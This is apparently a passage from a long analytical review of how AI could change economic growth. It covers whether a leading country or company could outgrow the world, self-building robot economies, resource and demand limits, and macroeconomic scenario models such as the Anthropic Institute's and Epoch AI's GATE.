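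Outsiders may not be able to tell how large a company's lead is. Cunningham and colleagues list the measurements that AI companies could usefully publish, and the biggest unknowns include how fast algorithms improve inside those companies and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

The most direct treatment of this question is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay its author calls speculative. Its main argument is about growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger. In a world of two economies that don't trade or share technology, one with 60 per cent of output and the other with 40, the shares never change if both grow at the same constant rate. But if each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, starting at 6 per cent a year for the larger and 4 per cent for the smaller,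 the larger one's share rises to 69 per cent after ten years, 86 per cent after 15 and 93 per cent after 16.

Trade changes who can win such a race, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought considers this plausible for a country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by the essay's estimate, a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Leaving the world market would be costly, since no country has the whole supply chain for advanced chips, but a country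 might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance.

Forethought finds it much harder to answer the objection that other countries could copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph showing that it performed better with more computation per answer. Rivals can also pay to use a model and train their own on its output, or buy a robot and take it apart.

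Commercial incentives would spread the technology further. American companies with abundant AI researchers would still need factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. Forethought imagines AI systems from competing American companies instructing workers in German factories on how to build robots. Germany would then have the robots and the ability to build more. A government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Export controls currently restrict American sales of AI chips, yet the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, presents technology exports as a route to American dominance.

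Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or a bloc of allies might make it against authoritarian rivals.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would become easier once AI systems did all the research, because no employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the research team. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The argument is reasonable for research methods, which a company can keep inside a data centre. It is much weaker for products, because customers have to be able to use them, and rivals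 with capable AI would be better at working out how they were made.

Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though a company would find it easier to coordinate its actions. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, or about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that built more machines, and the stock doubled every month, it would pass that total in nine months ($1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion). But Forethought estimates that soon after AI matches people at all work, the doubling time would be about a year. The company would then need almost nine years, and competitors would probably have caught up in AI by that time. In a later note, the author calls the scenario more plausible than the essay first suggested, because a burst of progress in AI software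 might come before the industrial expansion and shorten the doubling time.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to acquire resources that only one party can use at a time. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought suggests that a country with a large but temporary lead could claim much of the rest. Other countries could later copy its solar collectors, but the best places to put them might already be taken.

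## Could a machine sector outgrow human industry?

A machine sector could outgrow human industry within a few decades if machines could do all the work of building more machines. A firm with human workers that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If the workers are machines too, the owners can add workers and equipment together, and the thousandth factory produces as much as the first. The sector then grows at a steady rate:

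growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose that a machine sector's capital (its robots, chips, buildings and tools) produces goods worth as much as itself each year. If the owners reinvest half of these goods and a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the sector grows by 40 per cent a year (0.5 × 1 − 0.1). If it starts at 1 per cent of the size of human industry, which grows by 3 per cent a year, it gains 37 per cent a year on human industry and matches it in about 12 years (ln 100 / 0.37). The starting size matters little, since a sector a tenth as large would need only six more years. These figures assume that new machines start work as soon as they leave the factory. If each year's machines start only at the end of the year, a sector that begins at 1 per cent takes 15 years.

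Output per unit of capital matters much more:

| Output per unit of capital | Growth of the machine sector | Years to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 12 |
| 0.67 | 23% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 38 |
| 0.33 | 7% | 126 |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | never |

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* uses an example in which an economy's capital is worth three years of its output, so each unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year. A machine sector with equally productive capital would need more than a century to overtake human industry if it reinvested half its output, or 34 years if it reinvested 80 per cent. It could do so sooner only if its capital were much more productive.

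### When machines stop helping workers and start replacing them

Machines have mostly raised wages so far, but they could also leave human workers behind. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* explains both outcomes with one model. In the model, every job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that does a builder's accounts makes the builder's own work worth more. But a computer can also replace the builder. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and the first effect is stronger. As they get cheaper, replacement becomes the stronger effect.

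In the simplest version, output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

A is technology, L is labour, K is ordinary capital and M is computers that work alongside labour. Labour is the sum of human workers and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines would cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any, and the economy grows at

(g_A + α g_H + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

where g_A is the growth of technology, g_H is the growth of the human population and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing at 1 per cent a year and population at 1.5 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, so d is about 35 per cent. This gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year.

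Once machines are cheap enough to do human jobs, companies can buy labour at a price that falls as fast as computer prices. The formula no longer includes population growth, and the 0.25 for labour is added to the 0.02 for computers. Growth rises to (1 + 0.27 × 35) / 0.23, which is about 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that people keep a fifth of labour's original 0.25, doubling takes 27 months.

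The number of machine workers grows even faster. With these figures, it rises by about 80 per cent a year and doubles every ten months, while the human population takes 46 years to double. Hanson also models a gradual takeover, in which machines first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. On plausible assumptions, their share of all jobs rises from a quarter to three-quarters in four years.

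Hanson ignores wear and tear and assumes that companies can build machines instantly, both of which exaggerate growth. Other assumptions understate it, namely that returns diminish even when all inputs increase together and that technology improves no faster when the economy grows faster. A more important weakness is the assumption that a machine worker costs no more than its computer. Robots also need motors, metal and batteries, which don't halve in price every two years. If the price of a complete machine worker fell by only 5 per cent a year, the same formula would give growth of about 13 per cent, still three times the original rate.

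Hanson also cited an extrapolation from economic history, which gave a median date of around 2025 for when the economy would start doubling every year or two. That date has passed without such a change, although the projection had a wide margin of error.

### Korinek's economy without people

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has studied whether a machine economy needs people. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) describes both people and machines as entities that absorb resources, such as food or electricity, and supply work. Conventional economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects that firms invest in. In Korinek's description, either population grows if each member gets more than it needs for upkeep and replacement, and shrinks if each gets less.

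In Korinek's main example, output depends on the combined work of people and machines and on a fixed supply of a scarce resource, such as land. Suppose instead that an economy consists only of machines, with no human workers, owners or customers. Its output is the square root of the number of machines, and each machine needs 0.1 units of output for upkeep. Fifty machines produce about 7 units and need only 5, so their number grows. Two hundred produce about 14 and need 20, so their number shrinks. The economy settles at a hundred machines, which produce 10 units and use all 10 for upkeep.

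*Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a commercial version of the same scenario. In it, algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which build mines, roads and factories to make robots for other such companies. This economy would show every outward sign of growth, although the essay describes it as pointless.

Korinek's result shows that a machine-only economy is possible if machines can do all the necessary work, but not that it would outgrow human industry. In the example, the fixed supply of land stops growth at a hundred machines, and only better technology would allow more.

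Korinek also thinks the machine side of the economy is already outgrowing the human side. An article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business reports that the machine-driven economy has grown at double-digit rates for two decades, while the human-driven economy has been fairly stagnant. A later Darden article, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, gives the period as one decade. Neither article includes the data behind the estimate, so readers need to know what Korinek counts as machines.

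In the slides for *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek counts all American investment as machine absorption. In mid-2018 this came to $3.6 trillion a year, or 18 per cent of GDP, compared with $13.9 trillion of human consumption. But investment includes houses built for people to live in. It also can't be what grew at double-digit rates, because growth of 10 per cent a year for two decades would have roughly tripled its share of the American economy, which did not happen.

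The later Darden article uses technology companies such as Google and Facebook as examples of the machine side. Their spending may well have grown that fast, but it was much smaller. They spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, about 0.1 per cent of American GDP. Korinek notes that official figures miss a lot of what machines absorb, because companies record it as an ordinary business expense.

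Falling prices could explain part of the growth. Korinek points out that the goods machines absorb get cheaper faster than the goods people consume, so growth looks faster when measured in machine goods. If spending on computers rises by 3 per cent while their price falls by 10 per cent, companies buy 14 per cent more computing. The extra computing is real, but people still designed, built and paid for nearly all of it. The double-digit figure is therefore evidence of heavy human investment in technology rather than of a machine sector building itself.

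### How fast could robots build robots?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed case for such a sector in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder starts from AI that can do any work a person can do at a computer. Such a system could also control a robot, since remote work already includes spatial reasoning and real-time control. Robots have lacked a competent controller, but their hardware is mostly good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

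Robot labour would also be cheap. A humanoid robot uses parts much like a car's, so Binder assumes it would cost about $30,000 in mass production. If it worked day and night in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would do more than $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel and electronics. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series, combines tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out. It then calculates which mix of industries would reproduce itself fastest if robots did all the work with today's production methods. In that mix, machinery would rise from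 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 to 20 per cent.

The series adds costs and delays one at a time. The resulting doubling times, in years, are as follows:

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive minerals and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
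| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The growth rate is constant, so what Binder calls an industrial explosion is not explosive growth in the strict sense. If a tenth of the machine economy's capital wears out each year, the second row of the table implies that the capital produces about two-thirds of its own value annually. That is twice the ratio in Imas's example. The difference is plausible because much of today's capital is houses, shops and offices, which don't help to build factories. Starting at 1 per cent of the size of human industry, such a sector would catch up in about 23 years if it reinvested half its output, or about nine if it reinvested everything.

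Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy makes too little machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change industry by industry, with people's consumption held at its current level. In this model, production of machinery and metals doubles within months. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years and eventually doubles about once a year.

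Estimates based on robot factories are similar. In *How fast could robot production scale up?*, Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière examine component supplies and factory construction times. According to Binder, they find that production of established types of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months, and that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. People would do most of that early manufacturing, so these figures show how fast a robot industry can grow with human help.

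Binder later estimated faster growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows factories to change their methods to suit robots, for example by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months. But if factories keep their current methods, and robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, doubling takes about two years.

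The largest assumption is that machines do everything. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works for tasks that most people can learn, but it would fail for one that few people know how to do, such as repairing the most advanced chip-making equipment.

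### Energy, minerals and building time

Energy would probably hold back a machine sector more than any other physical input. Power plants require a lot of capital, and the economy already devotes a large share of its equipment to them, so there is little left to redirect. In Binder's model, energy production takes just over four years to double if plants run as they do now. Running everything around the clock cuts this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. The next doubling takes roughly two years.

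Oil is the only resource that would run short early. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's remaining oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore calculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. With plants running around the clock and all output reinvested, the economy doubles in about 1.4 years on nuclear power and 1.5 years on solar power, compared with 0.9 years on fossil fuels.

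The solar figure assumes batteries that store four hours of electricity. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this is too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More batteries would slow growth further, although factories that can stop at night need less storage than those that run continuously.

Metals are a weaker constraint. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, as miners moved to poorer deposits. This and a smaller increase for iron and other ores lower growth only from about 79 per cent a year to 77, because mining is a small part of the economy. Some materials could be harder to replace. Electronics uses gold and silver, and the same reader calculated that extracting today's output of both from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy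 produces.

Building time matters more in a fast economy than in a slow one. If capital can double every ten months, steel that sits in an unfinished factory for two years could have been used for more than two doublings. A two-year wait for buildings would raise Binder's doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years even if equipment arrived immediately. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

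Averages for whole industries could hide a bottleneck in one product. Another reader suggested that advanced chips might be the hardest thing to double every year, because making them is complex and has long lead times. Binder doubts it, since chips are a small share of the capital that a machine economy needs, but admits to not having studied the question in detail. Even with that small share, a chip shortage could limit growth if nothing else can do the chips' job. Older types of chip, which are easier to make in quantity, might be good enough for many robots.

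None of these limits prevents a machine sector from growing much faster than human industry, though together they could plausibly lengthen its doubling time from one year to three or four. With a four-year doubling time, the sector would grow by about 17 per cent a year and, starting at 1 per cent of the size of human industry, would take 32 years to match it.

### Land and the knife edge

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that such results depend on a fragile assumption, that doubling capital exactly doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than capital, growth eventually slows, and if it rises slightly more, growth becomes explosive. Economists call this a knife edge. For example, in one of Hanson's variants, where technology improves with experience, shifting just one percentage point of labour's share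 of income to machines is enough to turn steady growth into unlimited acceleration.

Land is the most obvious reason why output might rise less than capital. Suppose that the machine sector in the opening example has a fixed amount of land. If land receives 5 per cent of its income, a 1 per cent increase in capital raises output by only 0.95 per cent. The sector's growth then slows as it expands:

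| Land's share of the sector's income | Years to draw level with human industry |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 |
| 5% | 16 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 15% | 39 |
| 20% | never |

Hammond is right that a departure from the knife edge changes the very long run completely. But a machine sector doesn't have to grow for ever to overtake human industry. A small departure would delay the overtaking by only a few years, though a large one could prevent it. The example also puts machines at a disadvantage by assuming that their technology never improves, while the 3 per cent growth of human industry presumably includes some new technology that machines could use too.

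Hammond's other main objection to the models is that returns to scale in one firm need not appear in the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with those. This is a good reason to doubt models in which growth keeps accelerating. It is a weaker objection to Binder's calculation, which assumes no increasing returns and adds up the needs of every industry separately.

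Hammond also observes that countries differ in income mainly because of technology and institutions, and that Qatar's almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has kept their wages low. But Qatar imported workers without expanding its factories and power stations at the same rate. No country has yet been able to manufacture both workers and their equipment, so historical comparisons can't show whether that would work.

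Hammond expects AI to bring a dramatic but temporary acceleration. He struggles to imagine 30 per cent annual growth lasting, partly because existing institutions couldn't cope with it. In response to similar doubts, Binder argues that if one country or state banned the robots, others would gain by allowing them.

### Who would buy the output?

A machine sector could also stop growing for lack of demand. Imas gives the example of an island where 100 workers and 10 owners eat fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the fishing and harvesting, and the workers lose their income. The owners each want only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so together they buy 200 items, although the machines could supply 10,000. Most of the machines stand idle, and nobody has a reason to build more.

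Imas then gives a numerical example of a whole economy, in which workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners spend 20 per cent. Before automation, workers receive 60 per cent of income, so people spend an average of 62 per cent of each extra dollar. Basic spending, which doesn't depend on income, is 38. Total output must equal total spending, so it is 38 / (1 − 0.62), or 100. Automation then cuts the workers' share of income to 5 per cent, so people spend an average of only 23.5 per cent of each extra dollar. Lower prices raise basic spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

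This version leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, output can stay at 100 only if companies invest more than half of that output, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. A self-building machine sector would provide them. In the opening example, the sector reinvests half of its output, and a robot that pays for itself in six weeks is a very profitable investment. The orders for steel, chips and electricity would come from companies building more robots.

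Hammond thinks owners can't keep spending all their income on more capital, because production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse, leaving something like China's empty "ghost cities". Korinek rejects the premise that an economy needs people to provide demand, because machines in the model produce solely for other machines. In the discussion of Binder's series, one reader asks who would buy a new car every other day. Another answers that someone building automated factories on an alien planet wouldn't need the local animals as customers.

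Both sides are partly right, because a lack of consumers would limit a commercial machine sector much more than one built for an arms race. Owners who ultimately want to sell things to consumers would stop investing when they expected no more customers. Owners who want military power or control of resources might never stop, and Binder expects competition to push countries and companies in that direction. If two countries start out equal and can grow at 80 per cent a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

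Too little saving could also slow a machine sector. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for all the capital. Automation eventually lowers wages, so workers save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, the losses disappear. A machine sector whose owners reinvest their profits also wouldn't depend on wages for its capital.

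Imas concludes that AI is unlikely to shrink the economy. Automation would probably be gradual, people keep finding new things to want, and governments could respond, for instance by giving every citizen a share in a public investment fund. Weak demand is more likely to slow growth than to reverse it.

### Falling behind without shrinking

Human industry could become a small part of the economy and still be larger than it is today. After 20 years in the opening example, it accounts for only 6 per cent of total output but has grown by 82 per cent. It might grow faster than before, since it could buy cheaper machines and adopt some of the machine sector's technology. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a similar outcome for workers, whose long-run wages stagnate while economic growth becomes explosive.

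Human industry would shrink only if machines took something that it needs and can't replace. If electricity makes up 10 per cent of a human-run bakery's costs, for example, and machine owners bid up the price of electricity fivefold, the bakery's total costs rise by 40 per cent. The bakery also needs land, and robots couldn't make more of that as they could with ovens.

Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have modelled this difference, as summarised in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018). In their model, if machines can reproduce every scarce input, workers' share of income falls towards zero, but workers need not be worse off. If land or another input stays scarce, its owners eventually take all the gains and workers lose. A government could then tax that input and give the money to workers without discouraging production, since a tax on land doesn't reduce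 the amount of land.

Korinek's model of people and machines makes a harsher prediction. As machines keep improving, the human population itself eventually falls towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep control of all the resources, and machines own nothing beyond their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that people need for their own goods.
- Machines need something that only people can make.

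The second condition looks unlikely, because both people and machines use energy and land. The third would fail if machines could do all human work, and the outcome would then depend on ownership. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) suggests guaranteeing people a basic income or reserving some resources for them. In Hanson's model, human incomes could rise quickly while wages collapse if people keep a constant share of the capital, but a factory worker who owns no shares would not benefit.

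### The data centre boom

Data centres are the closest thing to a machine sector today. They consist almost entirely of machines, companies are building them very quickly, and their output includes work that people used to do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, driven by current and expected demand for AI services.

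Data centres do not build other data centres, however. People still run the chip factories, pour the concrete and connect the power lines, and the money comes from investors and customers in the rest of the economy. The growth in computing capacity, 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's count, can't go into the formula for a self-building sector because it would slow sharply if outside spending stopped.

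Outside investment could still matter a great deal later. In a simple version of Binder's model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a fully automated sector each year. The economy doubles in about five years if that share is 13 per cent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is only 0.1 per cent. The data centre boom suggests that investors would readily supply such sums, but the sector would first have to be able to build itself.

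The boom has already made some inputs scarcer for everyone else. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have surged for goods that data centres need, such as memory chips, and that these increases, along with higher software prices, have raised overall inflation. Binder similarly expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers at the start of an industrial explosion. Manufacturers of other electronics now pay more for memory, but higher prices also encourage chip companies to build more factories, whereas they would not increase the supply of land.

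## How much faster would the whole economy grow, and how soon?

AI has had little measurable effect on American economic growth so far. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 but barely above the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI, and that AI's contribution still appears small.

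Some economists already see AI's effect in the economic figures. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson thought an AI take-off was visible in February, when the government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, each produced more on average. But the 403,000 jobs removed from the estimate are only about a quarter of one per cent of American employment, and the revision doesn't show that AI was the cause. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also found signs of AI in the revised data available by March. Another economist, Torsten Slok, found none in employment, productivity, inflation or the profit margins of large companies outside the seven technology giants.

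Shallow use of AI would explain a small effect. By August 2025, 55 per cent of Americans said they used AI. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, notes that it has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did at the same stage. But someone who asks AI to draft one email counts as a user, and so does someone who uses it for half their work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that adoption was already widespread but shallow. The executives said AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived.

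### What GDP leaves out

GDP can miss some of what AI does for people, because it values goods and services at the prices buyers pay. Suppose a family used to pay a tutor $500 a year and now uses a free AI tutor that is just as good. The family still gets the lessons and can spend the $500 on something else, but GDP counts only the $500 purchase.

Better goods cause a similar problem. If a software company adds AI features that make its product 10 per cent more valuable and raises the price by 10 per cent, real output has gone up, but statisticians who miss the improvement will record inflation instead. Carollo and colleagues think new AI features may partly explain the recent rise in software prices. If software is 2 per cent of GDP, missing a 10 per cent improvement understates real GDP by 0.2 per cent.

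Firms that adopt a new technology first spend months retraining staff and reorganising work, which costs money before it brings any gains. Economists call the resulting dip and recovery in productivity a J-curve. Syverson (2026) describes AI as plausibly the newest general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the computer. Earlier general-purpose technologies sped up productivity growth, so a slow start for AI is weak evidence against a later acceleration.

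Uncounted benefits could not hide very fast growth for long. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so if true growth were 10 per cent while the statistics showed 2.5 per cent, those benefits would have to increase by more than $2 trillion every year. That is hard to believe while most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### One formula, very different answers

Economists can also estimate AI's effect from the bottom up. By a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, a fall in the cost of some tasks raises total factor productivity by roughly the saving on each task times that task's share of all spending. For AI that does or assists human work, this becomes

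TFP gain ≈ labour's share of costs × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × saving on each

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the formula to estimate a gain of about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a middle estimate almost ten times as large:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, middle | Aghion and Bunel, high |
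|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those worth doing with AI within ten years | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |

No input differs by more than a factor of about 3.5, but the differences multiply together. Aghion and Bunel expected AI to become worthwhile for many more tasks, partly because its costs were falling. The models of 2024 were also far weaker than today's, so Acemoglu's inputs now look low for what AI can do, though not necessarily for how much firms will use it.

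The formula also explains why AI's effect is hard to find in the national statistics. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and that firms used it for about a tenth of that work. With savings of 30 to 45 per cent and a labour share of 60 per cent, this implies that AI has raised productivity by around 0.3 per cent in total so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently revised its estimate of productivity growth in a single quarter from an annual rate of 3.6 per cent to 4.9 per cent, which changed the measured level of productivity by about as much as AI's whole estimated effect.

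### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues built a fuller model around this formula and used it to describe the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published their paper in September 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy, although the researchers present the paper's views as their own. Acemoglu and Benjamin Moll, both sceptical of very fast growth, were among the economists who commented on a draft, but nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions. The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

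The model divides jobs into cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and everything else. It assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 per cent of American workers, so it leaves out any rapid progress in robotics. AI either helps a person with a task or does the task alone. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means that slow progress on any one task can hold back total output.

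Without AI, GDP grows by 2 per cent a year. The three scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it helps:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
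| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nine-tenths of that share with no person involved. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

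GDP rises much more than TFP because investors supply more capital when automation makes it more profitable. The capital stock ends up 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI, and higher productivity accounts for less than half of the extra output. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds quickly, since companies can build computing capacity within a year or two and raise money for it worldwide. Growth would be slower if shortages of chips or electricity held up construction.

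Workers as a group gain almost nothing from the extra output by 2030. Wages rise outside cognitive work, but cognitive wages fall to 11.5 per cent below what they would be without AI, and overall unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent.

The model's treatment of innovation matters most for the question of machine inventors. The model uses an idea production function with λ = 1 and r = 0.35, close to the 0.32 in the earlier examples. But it treats research effort as a share of GDP, so AI increases research only by making the economy bigger. In the extreme scenario, research effort in 2030 is about a third higher than it would otherwise have been. That would eventually make the stock of ideas 10 per cent larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 per cent larger.

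The model therefore reaches 15 per cent growth with almost no contribution from faster invention. It also leaves out the possibility that millions of AI researchers multiply research effort a hundredfold, and new ideas in the model don't lead to more automation. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound", and Anthropic reports that more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Other reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, and some thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

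Even the 15 per cent rate comes mostly from a transition in which AI's share of all tasks rises from 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 to 30 per cent in 2030. Each newly adopted use adds to output, but this source of growth would end once AI did all cognitive work. Fast growth could then continue only if AI kept getting better at the tasks it already did, robots took over physical work or research sped up. The model stops at 2030, before growth would depend on any of these.

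### GATE and its obstacles

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) produces fast growth more readily. In GATE, investors buy chips and pay for better algorithms, which lets AI do more tasks and provides more AI labour for each task. This creates an economic feedback loop even if the economy's general technology doesn't improve.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the standard version may exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of all economically useful tasks. It passes 30 per cent a year, the rate they call explosive, when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent. The standard version also predicted growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They therefore added three obstacles:

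- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 per cent of tasks.
- People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

Even with all three obstacles, growth is 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth passes 30 per cent a year at around full automation.

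The third obstacle limits output more than it may seem to. At GATE's standard elasticity of substitution, about 0.61, unlimited AI labour on 40 per cent of tasks could raise output 3.7-fold if displaced workers moved to the other tasks, but only 2.2-fold if they didn't. In practice, many would move, though perhaps not quickly, so assuming that none do probably overstates this bottleneck.

GATE's investment figures are much harder to believe. The model calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The first two obstacles lower first-year investment from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, still far above the actual level. Potlogea and Ho see some reason to think the world invests too little, since AI that could do all human work would replace labour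 worth about $50 trillion a year. They also accept that investors may know of problems the model leaves out. If the investors are right, growth will be slower than GATE predicts, because its fast growth depends on this investment.

The model also omits the robots that physical tasks would need and the slow spread of technology through firms, both of which could slow growth. It also leaves out TFP growth and a rapid feedback loop in AI software, which could speed it up. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should be optimistic about faster growth but not confident of it.

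### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively and that standard growth theory allows the economy to do the same. But they think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be a huge change, because growth of 4.7 per cent a year doubles income in 15 years. At 16.6 per cent a year, income would grow tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

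They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold, one of which is that automation is fast and covers the whole economy. The shallow use of AI today and the amount of physical work it can't yet do both support their doubts. But growth may not require automation throughout the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does only 30 per cent of all tasks and none of the physical ones. The speed of automation is therefore harder to assume than its coverage, because firms would have to reorganise a large part of office work within a few years.

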